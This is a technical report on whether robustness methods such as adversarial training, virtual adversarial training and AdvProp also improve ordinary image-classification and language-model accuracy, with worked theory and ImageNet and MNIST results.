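# Robustness techniques that improve standard machine learning performance

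## What robustness research aims at, and what would count as spillover

Robustness, in machine learning, is how well a model keeps performing when something disturbs its inputs, weights or training data, whether by chance or on purpose. The best-known way to improve it is adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples deliberately altered to make it fail. In image recognition, models trained this way usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Yet in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Cihang Xie and colleagues used a related method, AdvProp, to reach a record 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the field's main test. Several other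 methods that came from robustness research, or from work close to it, have also made models better at ordinary tasks.

Some people see these cases as capabilities spillover (or a "capabilities externality"), meaning that research intended to make AI robust or safe ended up making it more capable in general. Whether they are right depends on several different facts, and a benchmark record is enough to establish only one or two of them.

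### Why researchers want robust models

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four safety problems. The others are monitoring (spotting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (building models that pursue human values) and external safety (protecting the surroundings a model operates in, for instance against cyberattacks).

One of their concerns is rare events. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or that appears on somebody's shirt. Each variant is uncommon, but a car that misreads one can kill someone. Their other concern is adversaries, such as someone who keeps altering a malicious program until a neural network that screens for malware fails to detect it. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial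 examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow and co-authors had already called such attacks a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, in which a faint pattern is added to a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had correctly labelled a panda. The pattern changed each value in the image by 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one a gibbon. Its confidence also rose, from 57.7% for the panda to 99.3% for the gibbon, according to the slides of the University of Idaho's *Introduction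 to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024).

The pattern looks like random noise, but random noise of the same size rarely works. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then raises the total, which grows by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With ε at 0.007 and *m* at 0.01, the total grows by more than 10, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random shifts raise the total about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

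### From the average loss to the worst loss

A neural network turns a picture into a probability for each possible label, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. A loss function *L* scores how wrong the answer is. The loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible over pictures *x* and labels *y* from some distribution *D*:

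$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The usual procedure is gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of labelled pictures and works out how slightly increasing each weight would change the loss. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

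An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels in whatever direction *raises* the loss. To keep the picture recognisable, the attacker must keep the change δ within a perturbation size ε, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall distance between the original and altered pictures.

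Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part asks for the most damaging change within ε, and the outer part asks for weights that do well even so. In practice each round has three steps:

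1. Take a batch of pictures and labels.
2. For each picture, search for the change within ε that raises the current network's loss the most.
3. Update the weights by gradient descent on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.

The search then has to start again, because the weights have changed and the old attacks may no longer work. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, supports the third step. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst-case input. Deep networks do not strictly meet those conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

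The min-max formula also shows how close adversarial training is to data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted, cropped or recoloured copies of pictures. Augmentation replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over random changes, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

### Projected gradient descent

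Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The cheapest one, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step: it moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This works badly when the loss curves sharply inside the permitted range. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original picture $x^{0}$:

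$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big),\; x^{0}-\varepsilon,\; x^{0}+\varepsilon\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value move by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and ran PGD for seven steps of size 2. To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the permitted range for each of five pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, but no guarantee, that PGD gets close to the worst case, at least among attacks that use gradients. PGD remains the usual choice, and the four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) all trained against a three-step version with ε = 4/255.

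Most modern systems go through pretraining, a long first phase on a large and general collection of data, and then fine-tuning, a shorter phase on data for a particular task. An adversarial method can be used at either stage, but its effect at one is a poor guide to its effect at the other. Adversarial training can still lower accuracy when it starts from a pretrained model. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), three passes of plain adversarial fine-tuning lowered one model's score on undisturbed images by 9.5 points and another's by 6.9.

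### Three test sets

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its main metric is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test photographs for which the model's top-ranked label is correct. For image classifiers, "standard performance" means clean accuracy.

ImageNet-C measures corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation photographs and applied 15 kinds of damage, among them noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Models are not supposed to train on these corruptions. Since fog hides more than a change of brightness does, the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early deep network. With $E_{s,c}$ as the model's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*:

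$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7. Unlike the min-max formula, mCE measures average-case performance, because the corruptions are not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

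The mCE partly reflects accuracy on clean pictures, because a model that makes fewer mistakes on those will normally make fewer on snowy ones too, even if snow hurts it just as much. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so this difference may explain a good part of the gap between their mCE scores of 76.7 and 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second score that counts only the *extra* errors caused by corruption, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. When accuracy and mCE improve together, researchers need to account for this overlap before interpreting the result as a link between robustness and capability.

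ImageNet-A consists of unaltered real photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it by adversarial filtering, which keeps only the images that a current model gets wrong. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and filtered them down to 8,925 using two ResNet-50 classifiers, one of which they had pretrained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned on the new set's 200 classes. A second filter, which limited how often the same misclassification could appear, left 1,452, from which they chose 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. By the paper's estimate, the graduate students who built the set scored about 90% on its images.

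### Four conditions for spillover

Calling a technique spillover from robustness research is a claim about cause and effect. A technique is a full case of spillover only if it meets four conditions: it outperforms the ordinary method given the same resources, it came from robustness research, leading systems use it, and it would not soon have been developed without that research.

**It wins an equal-budget comparison.** The ordinary method should get as much computation as the robustness method. This matters a great deal for methods that use PGD. AdvProp trains on each clean image and an attacked copy of it, so with *K* attack steps it needs *K* + 2 passes through the network where ordinary training needs one. With the default of five steps, it uses seven times as much computation. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, concede that this makes direct comparison with methods that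 use less computation "seemingly unfair". The choice of baseline also matters. Bunzel's robust ImageNet models trail ordinary models of the same architecture by 8.5 points and the best ordinary model on record by 17.9.

Controlled training runs, including experiments that change only the training data, are the best evidence of spillover. Theory can explain why a gain is possible, but it cannot predict the size of the gain on real photographs. Tests of the features a network has learned are useful mainly for judging whether an improvement will carry over to other tasks. Correlations across published models are weaker evidence because those models differ in size, data and training time all at once.

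To count as spillover, a technique must have **come from robustness research**. Papers usually show this through the problem the researchers set out to solve and the methods they built on, but the origins are often mixed. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulas like theirs back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who was publishing on the subject in 1939, and engineers had studied robust optimization for decades before anyone attacked a neural network. A method can therefore use the same mathematics as adversarial training without being derived from it. Researchers may also want both robustness and accuracy. As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended adversarial training partly because it lowered error on ordinary test data, and the NeurIPS tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* would, according to its abstract, treat the subject as more than a security question. AdvProp is hard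 to classify because it was designed to improve accuracy but used a tool from research on attacks.

**Leading systems use it.** Many methods win a benchmark and are then abandoned, so a technique counts as a gain in general capability only if the people who build the strongest models adopt it or a method derived from it. Published training recipes, technical reports and released code can show this directly. A technique's absence from these sources is much weaker evidence that it isn't used, because companies leave a lot out of what they publish about their best models.

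**The gain would not have arrived about as soon anyway.** If a group with no interest in robustness was a few months from the same idea, robustness research only moved the gain forward by a few months, which is a far smaller effect than creating it. The effect is also far smaller if a less demanding substitute was already available. No experiment can test this condition, so the evidence has to be historical: whether several groups found the idea independently, how similar the closest existing methods were, and how long the idea went unused after its ingredients were available. This is the hardest of the four conditions to establish, and much of the dispute over spillover is about it.

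## Theory and first experiments: adversarial training as a regularizer

Adversarial training might improve ordinary accuracy because it can work as a regularizer, something that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its training data. A network with enough weights can match the label of every training picture, wrong labels included, and still do badly on new pictures. This is overfitting. The usual remedy adds a penalty Ω to the training loss:

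$$\tilde{L} = L + \lambda\,\Omega$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty (closely related to weight decay) is the sum of their squares. Both tend to favour functions whose output changes gently with the input.

Training for robustness has a similar effect to regularization. If a network has to give the same answer everywhere near a training example, its output cannot change sharply to fit that example alone. For some simple models, the two are exactly equivalent.

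### Random noise as a penalty on slope

Engineers knew by the early 1990s that adding random noise to a network's training inputs could improve its results on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out why. Take a network with one input *x*, one output *y*(*x*) and a target value *t*, and add noise ξ with mean zero and variance η². If the noise is small, the output changes by about ξ*y*′ + ½ξ²*y*″, where *y*′ is the slope of the function and *y*″ its curvature. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

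$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (y-t)^2 + \eta^2 (y')^2 + \eta^2 (y-t)\,y''$$

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is a penalty on steep slopes. The third is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop showed that it hardly matters. The best-fitting function passes close to the average target at each *x*, so *y* − *t* averages to nearly zero. Training with noise therefore produces nearly the same network as training without noise but with the slope penalty.

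The derivation assumes small noise, a flexible network and a very large data set. The last assumption is slightly odd for a result about overfitting, which is mostly a problem with small data sets.

### Worst-case disturbances and support vector machines

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, replaced random noise with an adversary. A support vector machine classifies an input by the sign of **w**·**x** + *b*, and its loss on an example with label *y* (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − *y*(**w**·**x** + *b*)). Suppose an adversary may move the training examples, but the distances moved must add up to no more than *c*. If no straight boundary separates the two classes, then

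$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c}\; \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\| + \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

If the adversary's distances are Euclidean, ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight vector. Moving an example raises its loss by at most the distance moved times ‖**w**‖, so the total loss cannot rise by more than *c*‖**w**‖. Because the classes overlap, at least one example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss rises at the full rate. The adversary can reach the limit by using the whole budget on that example.

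The right-hand side is the loss of an ordinary regularized support vector machine, a method people had used for years without thinking about adversaries. Xu and colleagues then derived the machine's good performance on new data from its robustness, by treating test examples as disturbed copies of training examples. But their equivalence depends on the shared budget. The min-max formula for adversarial training gives each example its own worst case, which Xu and colleagues considered too pessimistic.

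### The logistic regression case

Goodfellow and colleagues analysed logistic regression, a simple model that outputs probabilities, when each example is attacked separately. The model computes a score **w**·**x** + *b*. The margin *z* is that score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−*z*)).

As in the linear model described earlier, the most damaging attack shifts every input by ε against the correct label. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖**w**‖₁. Adversarial training then minimizes

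$$\log\big(1+e^{-(z-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

This is exact because the fast gradient sign method finds the true worst case for a linear model. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the absolute weights add up to 3.5, so an attack with ε = 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.35. If an example has a margin of 1.0, the attack lowers it to 0.65 and raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.420.

The formula contains the same quantity as an L1 penalty, but inside the loss and not added to it, which changes how it behaves. Suppose the margin is 5 instead of 1. The attack still removes 0.35, but the loss rises by less than 0.003, because the model was nowhere near a mistake. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.03 would add 0.105 in both cases. So the pressure from adversarial training fades once the model is confidently right, while the pressure from an L1 penalty stays the same. (The support vector machine's penalty doesn't fade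 either, since its adversary can always move the budget to a misclassified example.)

The penalty from adversarial training stays large on examples the model gets wrong. At a margin of −3, the attack adds 0.336 to the loss, almost the full 0.35. A model too simple for its task will get many examples wrong, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training makes this underfitting worse.

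*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with standard regularization in models that predict a number. On records of 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. The paper also proves that the two methods can give the same solution, under conditions on how the inputs are distributed. But when a model has more parameters than data points, adversarial training with any perturbation size below a certain threshold gives the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly.

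None of these proofs covers deep networks. They make a regularizing effect plausible there, but its size is a matter for experiment. (The argument also has a version for disturbed weights, where a bound on test error helped to motivate sharpness-aware minimization.)

### The MNIST experiments

Szegedy and colleagues found that mixing adversarial examples into the training data regularized a network somewhat, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. The fast gradient sign method made adversarial training practical, and the first successful tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

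Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, on MNIST. Half the loss came from clean images and half from attacked copies, with ε at 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. That ε is large, but MNIST digits stay readable because they are nearly pure black and white. The network already used dropout, a common regularizer that switches off random units during training. Adversarial training lowered its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

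They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted, and its error was 1.14%. With adversarial training, four runs out of five reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Adversarial training also reduced the error on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%.

| Network | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
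|---|---|---|
| 240 units per layer | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| 1,600 units per layer | 1.14% | 0.782% |

This pattern fits the regularization account, since the network that overfitted more also gained more. But the effect is small in absolute terms. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% is about 36 fewer errors in 10,000 pictures, and the gain over the better ordinary network is only about 16. The large adversarial runs also used a new stopping rule, based on error on attacked validation pictures, so the attack was not the only change. Unequal computation is less of a concern, because the original maxout network had trained until its validation error went 100 passes without improving, and more training would probably not have helped it.

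Simpler regularizers did not reproduce the result. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Not every kind of robustness has a regularizing effect, either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network to reject images of pure random noise perfectly, and its test error barely changed.

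### Virtual adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label, because the attack works by making that label less likely. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues removed this requirement by attacking the model's current prediction instead. Their method, virtual adversarial training (VAT), can therefore use unlabelled pictures, which are usually much cheaper to collect. Training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data is called semi-supervised learning.

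VAT looks for the small change *r* that most alters the predicted probabilities *p*. It measures the alteration with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x+r)\,\big]$$

A single gradient step from the original picture cannot find this change. The divergence is at its minimum when *r* is zero, so its gradient there is zero and points nowhere. VAT uses the curvature instead:

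1. Run the network on the picture and store its predicted probabilities.
2. Pick a random direction and move the picture a minute distance along it.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence at that nearby point. This gradient leans towards the direction in which the predictions change fastest.
4. Rescale the gradient to length ε and add it to the original picture.
5. Add the divergence between the stored and the new predictions to the loss, and update the weights.

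Steps 2 and 3 are one round of power iteration, a standard way to find the direction in which a matrix stretches vectors the most. More rounds would give a better approximation, but one was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, one, two and four rounds gave errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. Training with one round takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training. For linear regression, the whole procedure reduces to an L2 penalty.

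Miyato and colleagues tested VAT on MNIST with different numbers of labels. Test errors were as follows:

| Labelled pictures | Ordinary network | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| 600 | 9.16% | 1.39% |
| 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% |
| 3,000 | 4.32% | 1.25% |
| 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.64% |

VAT's advantage shrinks from almost 20 percentage points to less than half a point, although the bottom row comes from a network of a different shape.

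The first four rows overstate VAT's advantage, though, because VAT also trained on more than 55,000 unlabelled pictures that the ordinary network did not use. *Virtual Adversarial Training*, the longer paper by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), includes a fairer control that uses the same pictures and the same kind of loss but moves each picture in a random direction. With 100 labels, random changes gave an error of 6.81% and VAT 1.36%. With 1,000 labels, the figures were 1.58% and 1.27%, a gap smaller than the variation between the random-direction runs. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, VAT lowered the error from 18.56% to 14.87%. So a good part of the benefit on MNIST seems to come from smoothing of any kind on unlabelled data, and choosing the worst direction adds to it.

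With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, a network with dropout alone had an error of 6.67%. Random changes lowered it to 6.30%, and VAT lowered it to 5.81%. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues also tried averaging nine random changes at every update and tuning the strength of the penalty. This took more computation than VAT but still performed worse, which is fairly good evidence that the adversarial direction itself matters, at least on small images.

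Ladder networks, which learn to reconstruct clean signals from noisy ones, got results similar to VAT's, with 1.06% error on MNIST using 100 labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several semi-supervised methods in one code base and found that researchers often underreported how well simple baselines do without unlabelled data. They also found that performance could drop substantially when the unlabelled set contained images from outside the labelled classes.

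### Scarce labels and very large corpora

Regularizers help most when data are scarce, as a small calculation shows. If the true value of a weight is 1 and each example gives a measurement of it with a variance of 4, the average of *n* measurements has an expected squared error of 4/*n*. Multiplying the average by 0.8 shrinks it towards zero and changes the error to 0.04 + 2.56/*n*, where 0.04 is the squared bias from shrinking and does not depend on *n*. Shrinking lowers the error from 1.00 to 0.68 with 4 examples, but raises it from 0.010 to 0.046 with 400. The two errors are equal at 36 examples.

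Someone who cares only about accuracy would use less shrinkage as the data set grows, and so would lose little accuracy. This isn't possible when adversarial training is used for security, because ε then depends on what an attacker can do rather than on the size of the data set.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found the predicted crossover when they trained networks on growing portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the data grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the conventionally trained ones.

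They also argued that unlimited data would not close the gap. In their artificial task, one input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak inputs gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label by changing each one slightly. In this task, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A robust model has to ignore information that is useful on clean data, however many examples it has.

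Scarce training data alone does not guarantee a gain. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), networks learned to tell waterbirds from land birds while an adversary altered the lighting. With 20 training pictures, stronger adversarial training sharply raised the error on clean pictures, and below about 200 pictures it even raised the error under attack. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the perturbation must also be one that a good standard model would have to ignore, which may be why MNIST gained more than CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), however, a moderate perturbation size improved results on clean recordings for both networks tested.

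Large language models have abundant labels, the opposite of the 100-label case, because during pretraining they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which the text itself supplies. If training goes through the corpus only once, every batch is new to the model, and there is little overfitting for a regularizer to prevent. The theory predicts that regularizers will have little effect here or do harm. Consistent with this, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, at a test of grammar and, after fine-tuning, at answering questions.

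The prediction reverses when text runs short and developers repeat it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models with up to a billion parameters and modelled the cost of repetition, in its simplest form, as an extra loss of

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *U* the number of distinct tokens, *R* the number of passes after the first and *P* a fitted constant. With a single pass *R* is zero and the cost disappears. With repeated passes, weight decay at ten times the usual strength cut *P* by about 70%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, restricted their models to 200 million tokens and found that the largest ones did best with weight decay over 30 times the usual setting. They expect such shortages to matter more, since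 computing power for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by only 3%.

These experiments tested dropout and weight decay, not adversarial training, so they are relevant to it only to the extent that it works as a regularizer. If it does, it is most likely to help in fine-tuning on small labelled sets and in pretraining on repeated text, where it would have to outperform weight decay, which takes almost no compute. ImageNet is an intermediate case. Its training set is large, and early adversarial training on it lowered clean accuracy, but training usually repeats the photographs many times, so a large enough network can still overfit.

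## Training on adversarial images to raise ImageNet accuracy

Adversarial training had improved accuracy on MNIST, but at first it did not do so on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Google's image classifier Inception v3 on batches of 32 photographs, replacing half of each batch with adversarial copies. The attack took a single step and changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network.

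Kurakin and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to the regularizing effect of adversarial training. The best ImageNet networks of the time still misclassified many training images, so a regularizer could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. They therefore recommended adversarial training for models that overfit and when security matters. The deeper network lost less accuracy, which fits this explanation, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence.

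Adversarial training also gave the networks only limited security. Accuracy under the one-step attack at full strength rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but an attack with many steps still reduced it to 1.5%. Training on multi-step attacks lowered clean accuracy further and did not make the network robust to those attacks.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes a problem called label leaking. A one-step attack that moves a picture away from its correct label leaves a predictable pattern, and the network learned to infer the label from that pattern. It then scored higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. To prevent this, the paper uses attacks that move each picture towards the label the network considers least likely.

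### Batch normalization and the two-distribution hypothesis

Three years later, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* put the loss down to a different cause, batch normalization. This is a type of layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale during training. For each feature, it computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch of pictures, and then rescales every value *a*:

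$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + \beta$$

The tiny constant *c* prevents division by zero, and the network learns the weights γ and β. At test time there may be no batch, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ² from training.

Batch normalization works well if all the pictures come from similar distributions. Suppose some feature averages 0 on clean pictures and 2 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. In a batch that is half clean and half attacked, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. Before scaling by γ and shifting by β, the clean pictures then average −0.71 instead of 0, and the attacked ones average +0.71. The batch statistics describe neither group accurately, and the later layers have to process both. Xie and colleagues hypothesized that this mismatch was a key reason adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

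They first tried training on attacked pictures and then on clean ones. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks (which slide small filters across a picture) that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. When trained only on pictures attacked with ε = 4, B3 reached 78.2% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When they switched to clean pictures after 175 epochs, or passes through the training set, B3 reached 81.5%. B7 reached 84.8% with the same switch, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. But fine-tuning on clean pictures might overwrite some of what the network had learned from the attacked ones, so they looked for a way to train on both at once.

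### The AdvProp procedure

AdvProp gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch normalization layers that only attacked pictures pass through. All the other layers are shared. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures and their labels.
2. Attack the network with PGD, using the auxiliary layers, to make an altered copy of each picture.
3. Run the clean pictures through the network with the main batch normalization layers and compute their loss.
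4. Run the altered copies through with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights by gradient descent.

The goal is therefore a sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

AdvProp drops the auxiliary layers after training, so the finished network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one. It classifies every test picture with the layers that processed only clean pictures during training, a sign of how far the purpose had moved from security.

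Training on adversarial images raised EfficientNet-B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%, the record mentioned at the start of the report. B8 beat a model with 9.4 times as many parameters that had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The gains were much larger on difficult pictures. B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 37.7% to 44.7%, and its mean corruption error fell from 59.4 to 52.9, far more than its 0.7-point gain in clean accuracy could explain.

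Larger networks gained more, with improvements of at most 0.4 points for those smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points for those larger. The best attack strength also depended on network size. B0 reached 77.6% with a one-step attack at ε = 1 but only 77.1% with a five-step attack at ε = 4. B7 did better with the stronger attack, reaching 85.2% compared with 85.0% for the weaker one. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from both strongly altered images and clean ones.

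They chose the best of four attack strengths for each network using the same validation photographs on which they reported results, which tends to overstate a method's accuracy slightly. This hardly matters for B7, since all four strengths beat ordinary training by at least 0.5 points.

### How much the separate layers explain

To test the hypothesis, Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with plain adversarial training, which used the same mixture of clean and attacked pictures but only one set of batch normalization layers. With ε = 4 throughout, clean accuracy was as follows:

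| Network | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The ResNet results support the hypothesis. Plain adversarial training lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 2.0 points, but training with the same attack and the auxiliary layers raised it by 0.8 points. The B7 result in the bottom row fits the hypothesis less well. Plain adversarial training raised B7's accuracy to 85.1%, so the auxiliary layers contributed only 0.1 of the 0.7-point gain.

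Xie and colleagues pointed out that their networks were stronger than those in the earlier experiments and that they had cut the perturbation size ε from 16 to 4. A weaker attack moves images less far from the clean distribution, and a large network may be able to handle both clean and attacked images without help. They tested this by running clean images through the auxiliary layers of networks trained with AdvProp. Accuracy dropped by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for B7, which suggests that the larger network represented clean and attacked images more similarly. Network size and a weak attack cannot fully explain the difference, however, because ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points at ε = 4. Xie and colleagues suspected that the architecture also matters, but left the question open.

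The separate layers made B7 more robust. Its mean corruption error fell from 56.0 with plain adversarial training to 52.9 with AdvProp, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 40.4% to 44.7%. The separate layers also let B7 benefit from a stronger attack. At ε = 6, its clean accuracy rose to 85.3% with AdvProp but fell to 85.0% with plain adversarial training.

B7's gain on clean images therefore looks mostly like ordinary regularization of a large network. A comparison with AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen transformations such as rotation and shearing, also suggests this. Compared with simple cropping and flipping, AutoAugment added 0.5 points to B0's accuracy and AdvProp at ε = 4 added 0.3. For B7, AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. AdvProp therefore gave the large network some benefit that AutoAugment did not, but their benefits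 overlapped.

The altered pictures may not even need to be harder to classify. *Easy Batch Normalization* (Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov, 2022) reversed the attack, shifting each picture towards its correct label, and sent these easier copies through the auxiliary layers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 93.81% accuracy with this method and 93.62% with AdvProp, while a ResNet-50 reached 94.62% with this method and 94.55% with AdvProp. The margins are tiny, and the results tables include no network trained in the ordinary way, so they do not show how much either method helped. But if the result also held on ImageNet, it would weaken the claim that the gain depends on finding a model's failures.

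### The cost of a five-step attack

With its default five-step attack, AdvProp needs seven times the computation of ordinary training, which makes a gain of 0.7 points less impressive.

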